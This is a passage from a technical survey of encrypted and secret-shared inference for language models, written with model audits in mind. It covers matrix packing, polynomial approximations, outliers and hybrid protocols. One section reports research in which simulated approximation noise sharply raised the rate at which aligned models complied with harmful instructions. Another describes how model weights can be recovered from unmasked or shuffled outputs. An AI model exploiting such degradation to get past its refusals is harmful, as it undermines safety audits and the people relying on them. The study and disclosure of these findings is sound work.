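| $i$ | $\mathrm{diag}_i(W)$ | $\mathrm{rot}_i(x)$ | Product in each slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 0, 3, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 6, 8, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 12, 1, 6, 3 |
| Sum | | | 16, 11, 17, 8 |

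The sum matches the ordinary product. For example, the first row of $W$ gives $2\cdot 1+1\cdot 2+0\cdot 3+3\cdot 4=16$. The method takes four multiplications and three rotations, since $\mathrm{rot}_0(x)$ is $x$. All four multiplications start from the same level, so the whole product uses only one level.

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would need 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 rotations. The baby-step giant-step method avoids most of the rotations by writing each $i$ as $jk+l$, for a fixed step size $k$, and grouping the terms:

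$$y=\sum_j \mathrm{rot}_{jk}\!\left(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{rot}_{-jk}\big(\mathrm{diag}_{jk+l}(W)\big)\odot\mathrm{rot}_l(x)\right).$$

The computing party makes the small rotations of $x$ once and reuses them in every group, then rotates each group's sum. The weights' owner can shift the diagonals in advance. For the 4-by-4 matrix, two rotations are enough. With a step size of 64, the large matrix needs 63 small rotations and 63 large ones, or 126 in all.

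### Why packing governs speed

Packing is the choice of which numbers go into which slots. It determines how many rotations a program needs and whether one step can use the result of another without rearranging it.

*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts one column of the activation matrix in each ciphertext, so a ciphertext holds one feature for every token. Each column of $XW$ is then a sum of these ciphertexts, each multiplied by a single weight, and needs no rotations. A 128-token prompt fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so MOAI packs up to 256 prompts together. An auditor with 300 prompts could fill a batch, though a customer with one question would leave most of the slots empty. Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per prompt on BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 with about 110 million weights. At that rate, a full batch would take about ten hours.

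Attention shows why the steps also have to fit together. With $Q$ and $K$ packed by column, MOAI computes

$$\mathrm{diag}_j(QK^\top)=\sum_i q_i\odot\mathrm{rot}_j(k_i),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the columns of the two matrices. The scores come out packed by diagonal, which MOAI's softmax can use directly. Multiplying the softmax output by $V$ gives columns again, ready for the next step. According to Zhang and colleagues, MOAI needs 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products in BERT-base, less than half as many as an earlier system called THOR.

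Packing also affects memory, even for unencrypted weights. The server must encode the weights as polynomials with very long coefficients before multiplying a ciphertext by them, and many methods repeat the same weights several times to save rotations. Llama-3-8B takes about 16 GB in a 16-bit format, but Jayashankar and colleagues found that its encoded weights would take 112 TB. When a packed vector repeats at intervals of a power of two, its encoded form also contains repeated values. Cerium stores each repeated value once, reducing the total from 112 TB to 982 GB without changing the result.

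### When the weights are encrypted too

These methods assume that the developer hosts the model, so the server can read the weights. In an auditor-hosted test, the weights are encrypted too, and some of the best shortcuts no longer work.

MOAI's rotation-free multiplication is an extreme case because it multiplies a whole ciphertext by one weight at a time, so each encrypted weight would need its own ciphertext. Eight billion ciphertexts of 24 MB each would take up about 190 petabytes. Cerium's compression would not help, because ciphertexts look random and contain no repeated values to remove. Without compression, Cerium's 112 TB of encoded weights would become roughly 224 TB, since a ciphertext has two polynomials and an encoded vector has one. Packing every weight only once would reduce this to about 6 TB at full ciphertext size, and less if the developer encrypted the weights at lower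 levels. The developer could send 6 TB to an auditor on hard drives, but the computation would need a packing method designed for encrypted matrices.

Jai Hyun Park (2025), in *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, reduces the multiplication of encrypted matrices to ordinary matrix multiplications, and reports multiplying two encrypted 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in 85.2 seconds on a single processor thread. The layers of Llama-3-8B contain about seven billion weights, equivalent to 416 matrices of that size. At Park's speed, multiplying them all by the activations for 4,096 tokens, or 32 questions of 128 tokens, would take about ten hours on one thread. Many threads or a GPU could shorten this considerably. The estimate leaves out bootstrapping, the non-linear functions and any repacking between steps, but it suggests that matrix products with encrypted weights could be feasible if the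 auditor processes many questions together. The weights would not need bootstrapping, because the auditor can reuse the original encrypted copies for each new batch.

The decryption key is a separate problem, because an auditor that had it could simply decrypt the weights. Instead of leaving the whole key with the developer, the two parties can split it into random shares with $s=s_1+s_2$. Decryption then becomes

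$$b+a\cdot s_1+a\cdot s_2,$$

and each party computes the term for its own share, adding some random noise to protect that share. If the developer sends its term to the auditor, only the auditor learns the answer. A third party could hold one of the shares instead, with the risk of collusion that any such helper brings. Even with a split key, a dishonest auditor could still pass off encrypted weights as answers.

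No published system appears to have run a whole language model on encrypted weights. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for running neural networks on encrypted data, assumes unencrypted weights and mentions encrypted ones only as a possible extension. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes a partly encrypted model, a modified BERT trained on a user's encrypted data. Training changes only small matrices added to the model, so multiplications between encrypted matrices stay small.

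### From BERT to Llama

NEXUS, published in 2025, was the first system designed to run a transformer under homomorphic encryption without interaction. NEXUS reported 51.84 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on four A100s, the generation of Nvidia GPUs before the H100, with a prompt of only eight tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that this figure is only the sum of timings for separate components. The components used incompatible packings, and the total left out the time to convert between them.

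THOR, also from 2025, ran BERT-base from end to end on one A100, processing 128 encrypted tokens in 602 seconds. It used versions of the diagonal method, which packs matrices by diagonal. In the same year, EncryptedLLM used GPUs to speed up encrypted inference on GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, by de Castro, Polychroniadou and Escudero, presents it as protection for customers' queries. MOAI extended its methods to Llama-3-8B, processing eight tokens in 224.53 seconds on one A100.

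Four later systems run Llama models with 128 encrypted tokens. Their times cover the prefill, which processes the prompt and produces the scores for the first token of the answer.

| System | Model and prompt | Hardware | Prefill time | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B; up to 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | Simulation of numerical errors |
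| Cerium | Llama-3-8B; 128 encrypted | 1 H100 | 370 s | Multiple-choice questions |
| Cerium | Same | 8 H100 | 62 s | Same |
| Cerium | Same | 8 B200 | 43 s | Same |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B; 128 encrypted | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | Error limits chosen by their simulated effect on the model |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B; 128 encrypted, 2 public | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | Error of 0.035% in the final internal values |
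| TurboFHE | Same | 8 H100 | 25.3 s | Same |

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) saves time by processing the public part of the prompt unencrypted before the encrypted part begins. It also designs attention to need almost no bootstrapping, and reduces unusually large activations so that simpler polynomials can approximate the non-linear functions. The experiments used consumer graphics cards. Slides from a later talk by Park and colleagues give a prefill time of 15 seconds for 128 tokens on eight newer RTX 5090 cards.

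The Cerium figures come from its September 2026 publication. Older comparisons, including those by Park and colleagues, use an earlier version's times of 295 seconds on eight H100s and 134 seconds on eight B200s. Most of Cerium's gains come from a compiler that merges thousands of small GPU tasks, along with the compressed weights and careful memory management. Llama-3-8B does not fit in the GPU's memory when encoded, so Cerium loads each layer's weights while the previous layer is running. It also keeps the most frequently used data on the GPU. Together, these two techniques made the program 12 times faster than letting the memory system fetch data as needed.

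Fan and colleagues first adapted a THOR-style packing layout to Llama-3-8B. A run took 1,651.9 seconds on one H100, much of it spent encoding weights. Their system, Themis, reuses each encoded diagonal for several ciphertexts and passes attention scores to softmax without repacking them. These packing changes make it 4.5 times as fast on the same hardware.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that automatically divides the work among GPUs. TurboFHE is nearly four times as fast as Cerium even on a single H100, where there is nothing to divide, and that improvement seems to come mainly from better encrypted algorithms. You, Yang and colleagues found that both frameworks took about 10.6 seconds per layer when running Cerium's own Llama program on one H100. TurboFHE's headline time comes from a different program, which the team rebuilt from a later version of the work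 by Park and colleagues. With eight H100s, the planner and TurboFHE's GPU code together made Cerium's program only about 10% faster.

For BERT, software made a much larger difference. You et al. ran THOR's method, with its packing and approximations unchanged, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with the original 602 seconds. Much of THOR's reported time therefore came from how its code used the GPU, which later systems could improve without changing the cryptography.

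*Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) uses GL, a newer scheme than CKKS that can multiply encrypted matrices directly. GL's ciphertexts and keys are so large that a simple GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small models. Terrazzo reduces this by processing the ciphertexts and keys in slices and keeping the weights at their ordinary size. With a full batch of 256 inputs to BERT-base, it takes 7.04 seconds per input on one RTX 5090, or about half an hour for the batch. On an A100 it takes 29.98 seconds per input, slightly longer than TurboFHE takes without batching. Terrazzo has no published results for a Llama-size model, where the memory it saves on weights would matter more.

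Compared with Cerium's unencrypted baseline of 0.03 seconds on one H100, Cerium is about 12,000 times slower and TurboFHE about 3,000 times slower. TurboFHE would need about an hour on eight H100s to run an auditor's 300 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each, if the machine had enough memory for each GPU to process a separate question. Using all eight GPUs on one question at a time would take about two hours, because dividing the work wastes about half of their capacity. SIGMA would need about 22 hours, including the time for its keys, to run the same number of questions through Llama-2-7B, though on only two less powerful GPUs.

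There is less evidence on accuracy than on speed. Jayashankar and colleagues found that BERT-base scored 69.3% both with and without encryption on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For Llama-3-8B, however, they used multiple-choice questions because the 128-token limit ruled out standard benchmarks. TurboFHE's error of 0.035% is small enough that it should rarely change an answer unless two options are almost tied. Al Badawi and colleagues also conclude that approximations that preserve the original model keep accuracy high for models up to the size of Llama-3-8B. An auditor would still want to compare encrypted and ordinary runs on prompts like its own, since questions about pathogens may produce activations outside the range for which the developer chose its polynomials.

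## Softmax, activation functions and normalisation

Softmax, SiLU and normalisation take little compute on ordinary processors, but they account for most of the rounds of interaction on secret shares and most of the levels used under CKKS. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix can take a single level, while the polynomials that Fan and colleagues substitute for the non-linear functions of Llama-3-8B take about 40 levels per layer.

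The number of levels a function uses does not determine its running time. Das and colleagues describe non-linear functions as the main source of overhead under both techniques, but in the THOR-style program that Fan and colleagues started from, these functions took only 5.3 of the 59.2 seconds per layer, compared with 44.8 seconds for matrix products. Their effect on running time under CKKS is largely indirect, because every level they use brings the next bootstrap closer.

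### Polynomials and intervals

Developers run a non-linear function under CKKS by approximating it with a polynomial. Evaluating a polynomial of degree $d$ uses about $\log_2(d+1)$ levels, and the number of multiplications between ciphertexts grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. Developers usually choose a minimax polynomial, which has the smallest worst-case error for its degree on a given interval of inputs.

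Fan and colleagues use a standard bound to show how the degree depends on that interval. If the interval has half-width $h$ and the largest permitted error is $\tau$, it is enough to have

$$d\ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s},$$

where $s$ measures how smooth the function is and $C$ is a constant that depends on the function. The bound is proportional to the width of the interval. Suppose degree 30 is enough for inputs from −12 to 12. The bound then gives degree 60 for inputs from −24 to 24, and degree 3,000 for inputs from −1,200 to 1,200. These polynomials would take five, six and 12 levels, respectively, and the last would need about ten times as many multiplications as the first. A lower degree may do in practice, since the bound is sufficient rather than exact.

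A larger permitted error also lowers the degree. Fan and colleagues needed an average degree of 64 for SiLU when they allowed an error of $2^{-12}$, or about 0.00024. When they allowed 0.02, the average fell to 23.

The polynomial is reliable only inside its interval. Near zero, $x/2+x^2/4$ approximates SiLU well, giving 0.3125 at 0.5, where the correct value is 0.3112. At 100 it gives 2,550 instead of 100, and polynomials of higher degree usually grow even faster. *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024) warns that a single input outside the interval can ruin the whole encrypted computation, because later steps use the oversized result. The developer must therefore choose between a wide interval, which takes more computation, and a narrow one, which some inputs may fall outside.

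### SiLU and GELU

GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, has nearly the same shape as SiLU. Both curves are almost straight at either end, so parties computing on shares can split each curve into pieces and use a polynomial only in the middle. They compare the input with the boundaries between pieces, which gives them a shared 0 or 1 for each piece. Since they can't see which piece applies, they evaluate all of them, multiply each result by its 0 or 1, and add up the products. BOLT and BumbleBee, which combine secret sharing with encryption, use three and four pieces respectively, according to *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

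SIGMA instead uses a lookup table of the difference between GELU and ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This difference is almost zero below −4 and above 4, so a small table is enough. A table for SiLU has to extend to about 11 in each direction for an accuracy of $2^{-12}$.

Under CKKS, a comparison would need a high-degree polynomial, so Fan and colleagues avoid comparisons by using one polynomial for the whole interval in each layer. Park and colleagues use an interval of either −16 to 16 or −24 to 24, chosen separately for different positions in the vector. This way, a few positions with large values do not force all the others to use the polynomial for the wider interval, which takes more computation. The amount of computation also depends on the number of inputs. Llama-3-8B applies SiLU to 14,336 numbers per token, so 128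 tokens fill 56 ciphertexts.

### Softmax

On shares, the parties subtract each row's largest score from the whole row, so that every score is zero or negative. They can then compute the exponentials by repeated squaring, using

$$e^x\approx\left(1+\frac{x}{2^t}\right)^{2^t}.$$

With $t=8$ and $x=-2$, eight squarings give 0.1343, and the correct value is 0.1353. Each squaring takes at least one round.

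The parties then divide by the sum of the exponentials. Goldschmidt's method multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor until the denominator is close to 1. To compute $1/0.8$, we multiply both by $2-0.8=1.2$, which gives $1.2/0.96$, and then by $2-0.96=1.04$, which gives $1.248/0.9984$. The numerator is now close to the answer, 1.25. The two multiplications in each step are independent, so the parties can do them in the same round.

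Finding the largest score would take many comparisons, so Fan and colleagues subtract a fixed upper estimate instead. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change softmax, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. But if it is too low, some scores may fall outside the polynomial's interval, and if it is too high, the interval has to be wider.

Exponentials on a wide interval would still need a high degree. CKKS systems get round this by dividing the scores by $2^k$, computing softmax on these smaller numbers, and then doubling the scores $k$ times with the identity

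$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i=\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

For the scores 0 and −4 with $k=2$, dividing by four gives 0 and −1, whose exponentials are 1 and 0.368. Squaring these and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.881 and 0.119. Repeating this step gives 0.982 and 0.018, which is the softmax of the original scores.

Park and colleagues use two doublings and a degree-15 polynomial for the exponential. The polynomial takes four levels and each doubling takes two, so the main computation uses eight levels, compared with 13 in the earlier algorithm they adapted. They compute the normalising factors separately. Each row of scores has only one such factor per doubling, so this side computation needs far fewer ciphertexts, and bootstrapping them takes little compute. Fan and colleagues also use two doublings in most layers of Llama-3-8B, but the first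 two layers need four and the last needs five because their scores are more spread out.

### Normalisation

RMS normalisation, which Llama uses, divides a token's vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. Layer normalisation, which BERT uses, subtracts the mean from every entry first. Sums and squares are straightforward under both multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, so the difficult part is the inverse square root.

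Newton's method starts from a guess $y$ for $1/\sqrt{a}$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$\frac{y(3-ay^2)}{2}.$$

For $a=4$ and a first guess of 0.3, the successive results are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998. Each step takes at least two rounds on shares, or two levels under CKKS. The method can diverge if the first guess is too large. If the guess is far too small, the estimate grows by at most half at each step. Parties working on shares can first locate the top bit of $a$ and scale $a$ into a narrow range, or use a lookup table, as SIGMA does.

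Scaling each number individually is much harder under CKKS. Newton's method needs less computation than a polynomial, but Park and colleagues point out that it uses more levels on a wide interval and may need more bootstraps. They chose a degree-128 polynomial for the inverse square roots in softmax. For the two normalisations in each layer, Fan and colleagues use polynomials with average degrees of 249 and 211, about ten times the degree they use for SiLU, because the inverse square root rises steeply near zero. Evaluating each of these polynomials still takes only about a hundredth of a second per layer, since each token needs one inverse square root.

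### Taming outliers

A few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest, and the approximation interval has to include them. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found inputs as large as 39 for softmax, 23 for SiLU and 2,244 for normalisation. Every number in a ciphertext goes through the same polynomial operations, so a few outliers increase the computation for all of them.

Some of the largest values arise when special tokens first appear in the input. These "attention sinks" attract a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Park and colleagues put a short, fixed prefix of such tokens before every prompt and compute its effects in advance, without encryption, so the extreme values occur there instead of in the encrypted part. This reduced the largest inputs to 33 for softmax, 11 for SiLU and 7.7 for normalisation.

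Other outliers recur at the same positions in the vector for many different tokens. An orthogonal rotation (a change of coordinates that preserves lengths) spreads them out. If a vector of 4,096 numbers has a single entry of 100 and zeros everywhere else, a suitable rotation turns it into 4,096 entries of about 1.6 in size. For any orthogonal matrix $R$,

$$(xR)(R^\top W)=xW,$$

so the developer can build the rotation into the weights in advance without changing the model's output. But SiLU acts on each number separately, so the rotation has to be undone before that step and cannot shrink SiLU's inputs.

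The two remedies work best together. The largest outputs of three weight matrices in Llama-2-7B were:

| Matrix | Unmodified | Prefix only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{down}}$ | 310.56 | 12.14 | 14.86 | 1.92 |
| $W_O$ | 10.12 | 9.91 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| $W_V$ | 5.89 | 5.88 | 4.60 | 4.74 |

For an audit, rotation is safer than the prefix because it leaves the model mathematically unchanged. Later tokens can attend to the prefix, so it could affect the answers. Unless the deployed service uses the same prefix, the auditor should ask for a comparison of ordinary runs with and without it.

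### Approximating the model or changing it

A close approximation of the original function lets the developer keep the original weights, whereas a cruder substitute requires retraining. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the model, 14 modify it and seven run it exactly.

MPCFormer (2023) belongs to the group that modifies the model. It replaces GELU with

$$0.125x^2+0.25x+0.5.$$

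At $x=0$ this gives 0.5 instead of 0, and at $x=-4$ it gives 1.5 instead of almost 0. Errors that large would disrupt a model trained with GELU, so MPCFormer retrains it through distillation, in which the altered model learns to imitate the original. Powerformer (2025), a system for homomorphic encryption, uses distillation to replace softmax with a power function and normalisation with a linear one. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists such substitutions among the main ways later systems improved on Iron, an early two-party system for transformers.

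An auditor who tests the retrained model learns about the deployed model only to the extent that distillation copied the behaviour being tested. A developer would normally distil on ordinary text rather than questions about pathogens.

Retraining can also make a model easier to approximate. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) first trains a transformer with an altered architecture, including a stage that keeps its activations in a narrow range, and then replaces the remaining non-linear functions with polynomials. The table compares the resulting loss with results for approximated Llama models, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

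| Model | What changed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (Park and colleagues) | Simulated numerical errors of $2^{-12}$ | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3-8B (Park and colleagues) | Same | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Llama-3-8B (Fan and colleagues) | Polynomials, run without encryption | 12.67 | 12.79 |
| 12-layer BERT-like model | Altered architecture and polynomials | 16.89 | 18.91 |

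The altered model lost the most, but over 80% of its loss came from the final switch to polynomials rather than from the new architecture, so more accurate polynomials might recover much of it.

None of these figures comes from an encrypted run. Fan and colleagues tested only 1,016 tokens and report no perplexity for the encrypted version, though it predicted the expected next token in all three runs of a single prompt. They chose their error limits by adding random noise to the model, aiming to keep the increase in perplexity to 0.001. The actual polynomials raised perplexity by about 0.12, as did a stricter set with an error limit of $2^{-12}$, so random noise poorly predicted the effect of polynomial errors.

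### Refusals

Perplexity averages over ordinary text, so it can stay almost constant while a model's rarer behaviour changes, including refusals, which are a particular concern for a safety audit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 520 harmful instructions and counted how often it complied. They estimated the approximation error of four systems and added random noise of that size to the model's internal values, rather than running the cryptographic protocols.

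| Simulated system | Harmful answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| BumbleBee | 20.56% | 11.28 |
| NEXUS | 21.15% | 12.93 |
| BOLT | 35.76% | 15.81 |
| Iron | 58.07% | 43.74 |

An auditor could notice increases in perplexity as large as these. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the amount of noise that weakened refusals most, they found cases that an auditor could hardly detect from perplexity. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.34% to 56.73%, while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the rate rose from zero to 37.48% and perplexity from 5.74 to 5.81.

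Noise in the first few layers caused almost all the damage. In those layers, harmful prompts normally produce activations that resemble one another and differ from those of harmless prompts. The noise blurred this difference, which may be why the model stopped refusing harmful prompts.

These results do not show that current encrypted systems weaken refusals. The noise that did the most damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat was nearly 200 times as large as the $2^{-12}$ error that Park and colleagues aim for, and polynomial errors may affect a model differently from random noise. However, the error of 0.02 that Fan and colleagues allow for SiLU is similar in size to the noise used to represent NEXUS. No published study appears to have measured refusals on an actual encrypted or secret-shared run.

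The error could mislead an auditor in either direction. Moderate noise could make the tested model comply with requests that the deployed model would refuse. With heavy noise, models produced gibberish, which counts as harmless in a test like this one, so a dangerous model could look safe.

### Inputs outside the calibrated range

Developers usually choose a polynomial's interval by running the model on sample text and recording the largest values. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, tested how well this works for small image classifiers. They calibrated one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that 5.2% of images from another digit collection, USPS, produced values outside the intervals. For a network that classifies photographs, none of the ordinary test images did so, but 46.7% did after slight rotations and noise chosen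 to push values out of range. When the team reproduced a sample of the digit failures under CKKS, every one led to an arithmetic error.

No comparable test of a language model seems to exist. Fan and colleagues compared activations on two collections of general English text and found them similar overall, though some layers differed. They widened the measured intervals by 20% as a precaution. Questions about pathogens, or the strange strings of characters that some attacks use to defeat refusals, may differ more from the calibration text than the two collections differ from each other. The developer cannot calibrate on the auditor's questions without seeing them, and because the values are encrypted, it cannot tell when a question pushes them out of range.

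Piecewise functions on shares are less prone to this problem because their outer pieces remain accurate for large inputs, provided the numbers still fit in the fixed-point format. Domain extension can give CKKS systems similar protection by adding polynomials that pull outlying inputs back towards the interval. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) explains that an outlier then causes a limited clipping error instead of a runaway value. The computation can continue, but the auditor would receive a plausible answer with no sign that clipping had altered it.

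Kern and colleagues go further and calculate intervals that provably contain every value the network can produce from any permitted input. This eliminated the failures in all their networks and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points in the worst case. Their method covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but they did not apply it to transformers.

Until something similar works for language models, the auditor should record garbled answers as failed tests, not as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer can also run the original and polynomial versions side by side, without encryption, on public prompts that resemble the secret ones. This takes little enough compute to cover thousands of refusals and odd inputs, and it would show how often the two versions disagree before anyone starts an encrypted run.

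## Protocols that combine encryption with secret sharing

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing have opposite weaknesses. Non-linear functions are hard to compute under encryption, while large matrix products on shares require enormous amounts of communication unless a dealer or a third operator helps. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured 18.4 GB of traffic for multiplying a 128-by-768 matrix by a 768-by-768 one with an older method that uses no homomorphic encryption, compared with 5 MB for its own encrypted method.

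Hybrid protocols do the matrix products under encryption and the non-linear functions on shares. This suits the two-party arrangement, because the developer and the auditor can both keep their secrets without involving a third party. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the usual guarantee. The auditor learns the answer to its prompt and some public facts, such as the architecture and the sizes of the matrices. The developer learns the length of the prompt and the size and timing of the messages, but nothing else about the prompt. This guarantee assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

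### Masking a matrix product

Let the developer's weights and the auditor's input be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}4\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}18\\38\end{pmatrix},$$

with all arithmetic modulo 64. The auditor encrypts $x$ under its own key and sends the ciphertext. The developer multiplies it by the unencrypted $W$, which gives an encryption of $Wx$, then picks a random mask $r=(50,41)$, adds it and returns the result. The auditor decrypts $Wx+r$, which is $(4,15)$ modulo 64. The developer keeps $-r$, which is $(14,23)$. These are shares of the product, since $4+14=18$ and $15+23=38$.

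The auditor cannot learn anything about the 18 from its 4, because the mask was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 63. The developer has seen only a ciphertext and its own random numbers.

Without the mask, the auditor could read off the weights. If $W$ had two columns, the input $(1,0)$ would return the first and $(0,1)$ the second. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, any 4,096 linearly independent inputs would be enough to recover it, and 32 prompts of 128 tokens could supply that many. Some fine-tuning protocols return $Wx$ unmasked. Shuffling the values is not a safe alternative to masking them. Li (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, lined up differently shuffled activations from Pythia-70m and GPT-2 and recovered close approximations of the weights with about a dollar's worth of queries.

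The mask also leaves the ciphertext's error exposed. If the auditor encrypts a number with an error of 2 and the developer multiplies by a weight of 3, the error becomes 6. BumbleBee uses an exact encryption scheme, in which the key holder can separate the error from the message, so an auditor that recorded its original error could work out the weight. To prevent this, BumbleBee has the developer hide the error under much larger random noise. The developer must also re-randomise the other half of the ciphertext, because multiplying by a weight changes that half in a way that reveals just as much.

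In later layers, the input is already split into shares between the auditor and the developer. The auditor encrypts its share, the developer adds its own share to the ciphertext, and the multiplication proceeds as before. Attention also multiplies two matrices that are both split into shares, such as $Q$ and $K^\top$. Each party can multiply its own shares, and BumbleBee uses one encrypted exchange to compute each of the two remaining cross terms.

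### Choosing without revealing the choice

Two parties can use oblivious transfer to select the right piece of a curve without a dealer's keys. One party, the sender, offers two messages, and the other, the receiver, gets one. The sender does not learn which message the receiver got, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

Suppose the developer has the number 20, the auditor has a secret bit that decides whether to keep it, and all arithmetic is modulo 64. The developer picks a random number, say 45, and keeps $-45 = 19$ as its own share. Through the transfer, the auditor receives 45 if its bit is 0 or $45+20 = 1$ if its bit is 1, and this becomes the auditor's share. The two shares add up to $45+19 = 0$ if the bit is 0 and $1+19 = 20$ if it is 1. In a real protocol, both the bit and the number are split into shares, so the parties run the transfer in each direction.

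Lu and colleagues use the smoothness of GELU and SiLU to save time. Near a boundary between two pieces, both polynomials give almost the same value, so the parties can ignore the lowest bits in the comparison, even if they occasionally choose the wrong piece. They can also combine the three comparisons for each input into a single transfer, which makes GELU about 35% faster. The resulting GELU can be off by up to 0.015 in the curved part, which is close to the error Fan and colleagues allow for SiLU, so an auditor would want the same check on refusals.

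### Why conversion is expensive

BumbleBee encrypts whole numbers modulo $2^{64}$ for its matrix products and uses the same range for its shares, so the masked values are already shares once they are decrypted. CKKS works modulo $Q$, a product of primes, and the mask has to be random over all values modulo $Q$.

If $Q=100$ and the true value is 18, the parties might hold 70 and 48, which add up to 118, or 18 modulo 100. If they treat these numbers as shares modulo 64, they get 6 and 48, which add up to 54. To get back to 18, they must subtract 100, or 36 modulo 64, but only if the original shares add up to 100 or more. As with truncation, neither party can tell this alone. They need the equivalent of a secret comparison for every number they convert, and another adjustment when they convert back.

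Each conversion also sends whole ciphertexts. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that converting two ciphertexts to shares and back sent 21 MB. This took 0.17 seconds at 1 gigabit per second with a 0.3-millisecond round trip, and 2 seconds at 100 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond round trip. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so EncFormer puts one vector in the real parts and another in the imaginary parts. It also drops the unused part of the modulus before sending. These two changes reduce the traffic to 6.4 MB and the times to 0.05 and 0.6 seconds.

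The auditor encrypts its converted share and the developer adds its own, producing a new ciphertext with enough levels for the next matrix products. The hybrids discussed here therefore need no bootstrapping.

### From Iron to EncFormer

Gazelle (2018) used this division of labour for image classifiers, and Iron (2022) applied it to BERT. The table shows published results for BERT-base with 128 tokens. Times are in minutes, and the headings give each network's bandwidth and round-trip time.

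| System | Figures from | 1 Gbps, up to 0.5 ms | 400 Mbps, 4 ms | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Iron's paper, quoted by Lu and colleagues | about 34 | – | – | 76.5 GB |
| BOLT | Re-run by Lu and colleagues | 8.9 | 16.9 | – | 59.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | Lu and colleagues | 2.6 | 4.9 | – | 6.4 GB |
| BOLT | Zhu and colleagues | 15.5 | 18.5 | 122.7 | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | Zhu and colleagues | 4.3 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 5.8 GB |
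| BLB | Zhu and colleagues | 2.5 | 3.8 | 13.2 | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | Zhu and colleagues | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 2.2 GB |

BOLT (2024) improved the packing for matrix products and used simpler polynomials for GELU. But its matrix products work modulo a prime and its non-linear functions work modulo a power of two, so it has to convert between the two moduli throughout the model.

BumbleBee (2025) removed most of those conversions and also compressed the encrypted results. Like some earlier systems, it stores matrices in the coefficients of polynomials. To multiply the second row of our $W$ by $x$, we can compute

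$$(4+6X)(5+2X)=20+38X+12X^2.$$

The middle coefficient, 38, is the answer, but earlier systems also sent back the other two, which are useless. In BumbleBee, the developer copies the encrypted polynomial, flips the signs of the unwanted coefficients in the copy, and adds it to the original. For example, adding $(7,-3,5,-2)$ to $(7,3,5,2)$ gives $(14,0,10,0)$. After correcting for the doubling, the developer fills the gaps with useful coefficients from other results. This cut the traffic for the 128-by-768 product from 30 MB to 5 MB, and the time from 0.66 to 0.51 seconds.

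BLB, also from 2025, uses CKKS and fuses neighbouring operations so that more of the work stays under encryption between conversions. But by Zhu and colleagues' count, it converts 168 ciphertexts per BERT-base layer, compared with 96 for BOLT. EncFormer (April 2026) converts 72. It could convert only 48, but it evaluates GELU's polynomials under encryption first and converts the extra results, which saves rounds on slow networks. It also packs each matrix product's output in the layout that the next product needs.

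Nimbus (2024) is another hybrid protocol. Das and colleagues list it among the hybrids tested on encoder models such as BERT, which process text but do not generate it.

EncFormer's speed comes partly from changing the model. It uses Powerformer's replacement for softmax,

$$\frac{(x+c)^5}{R},$$

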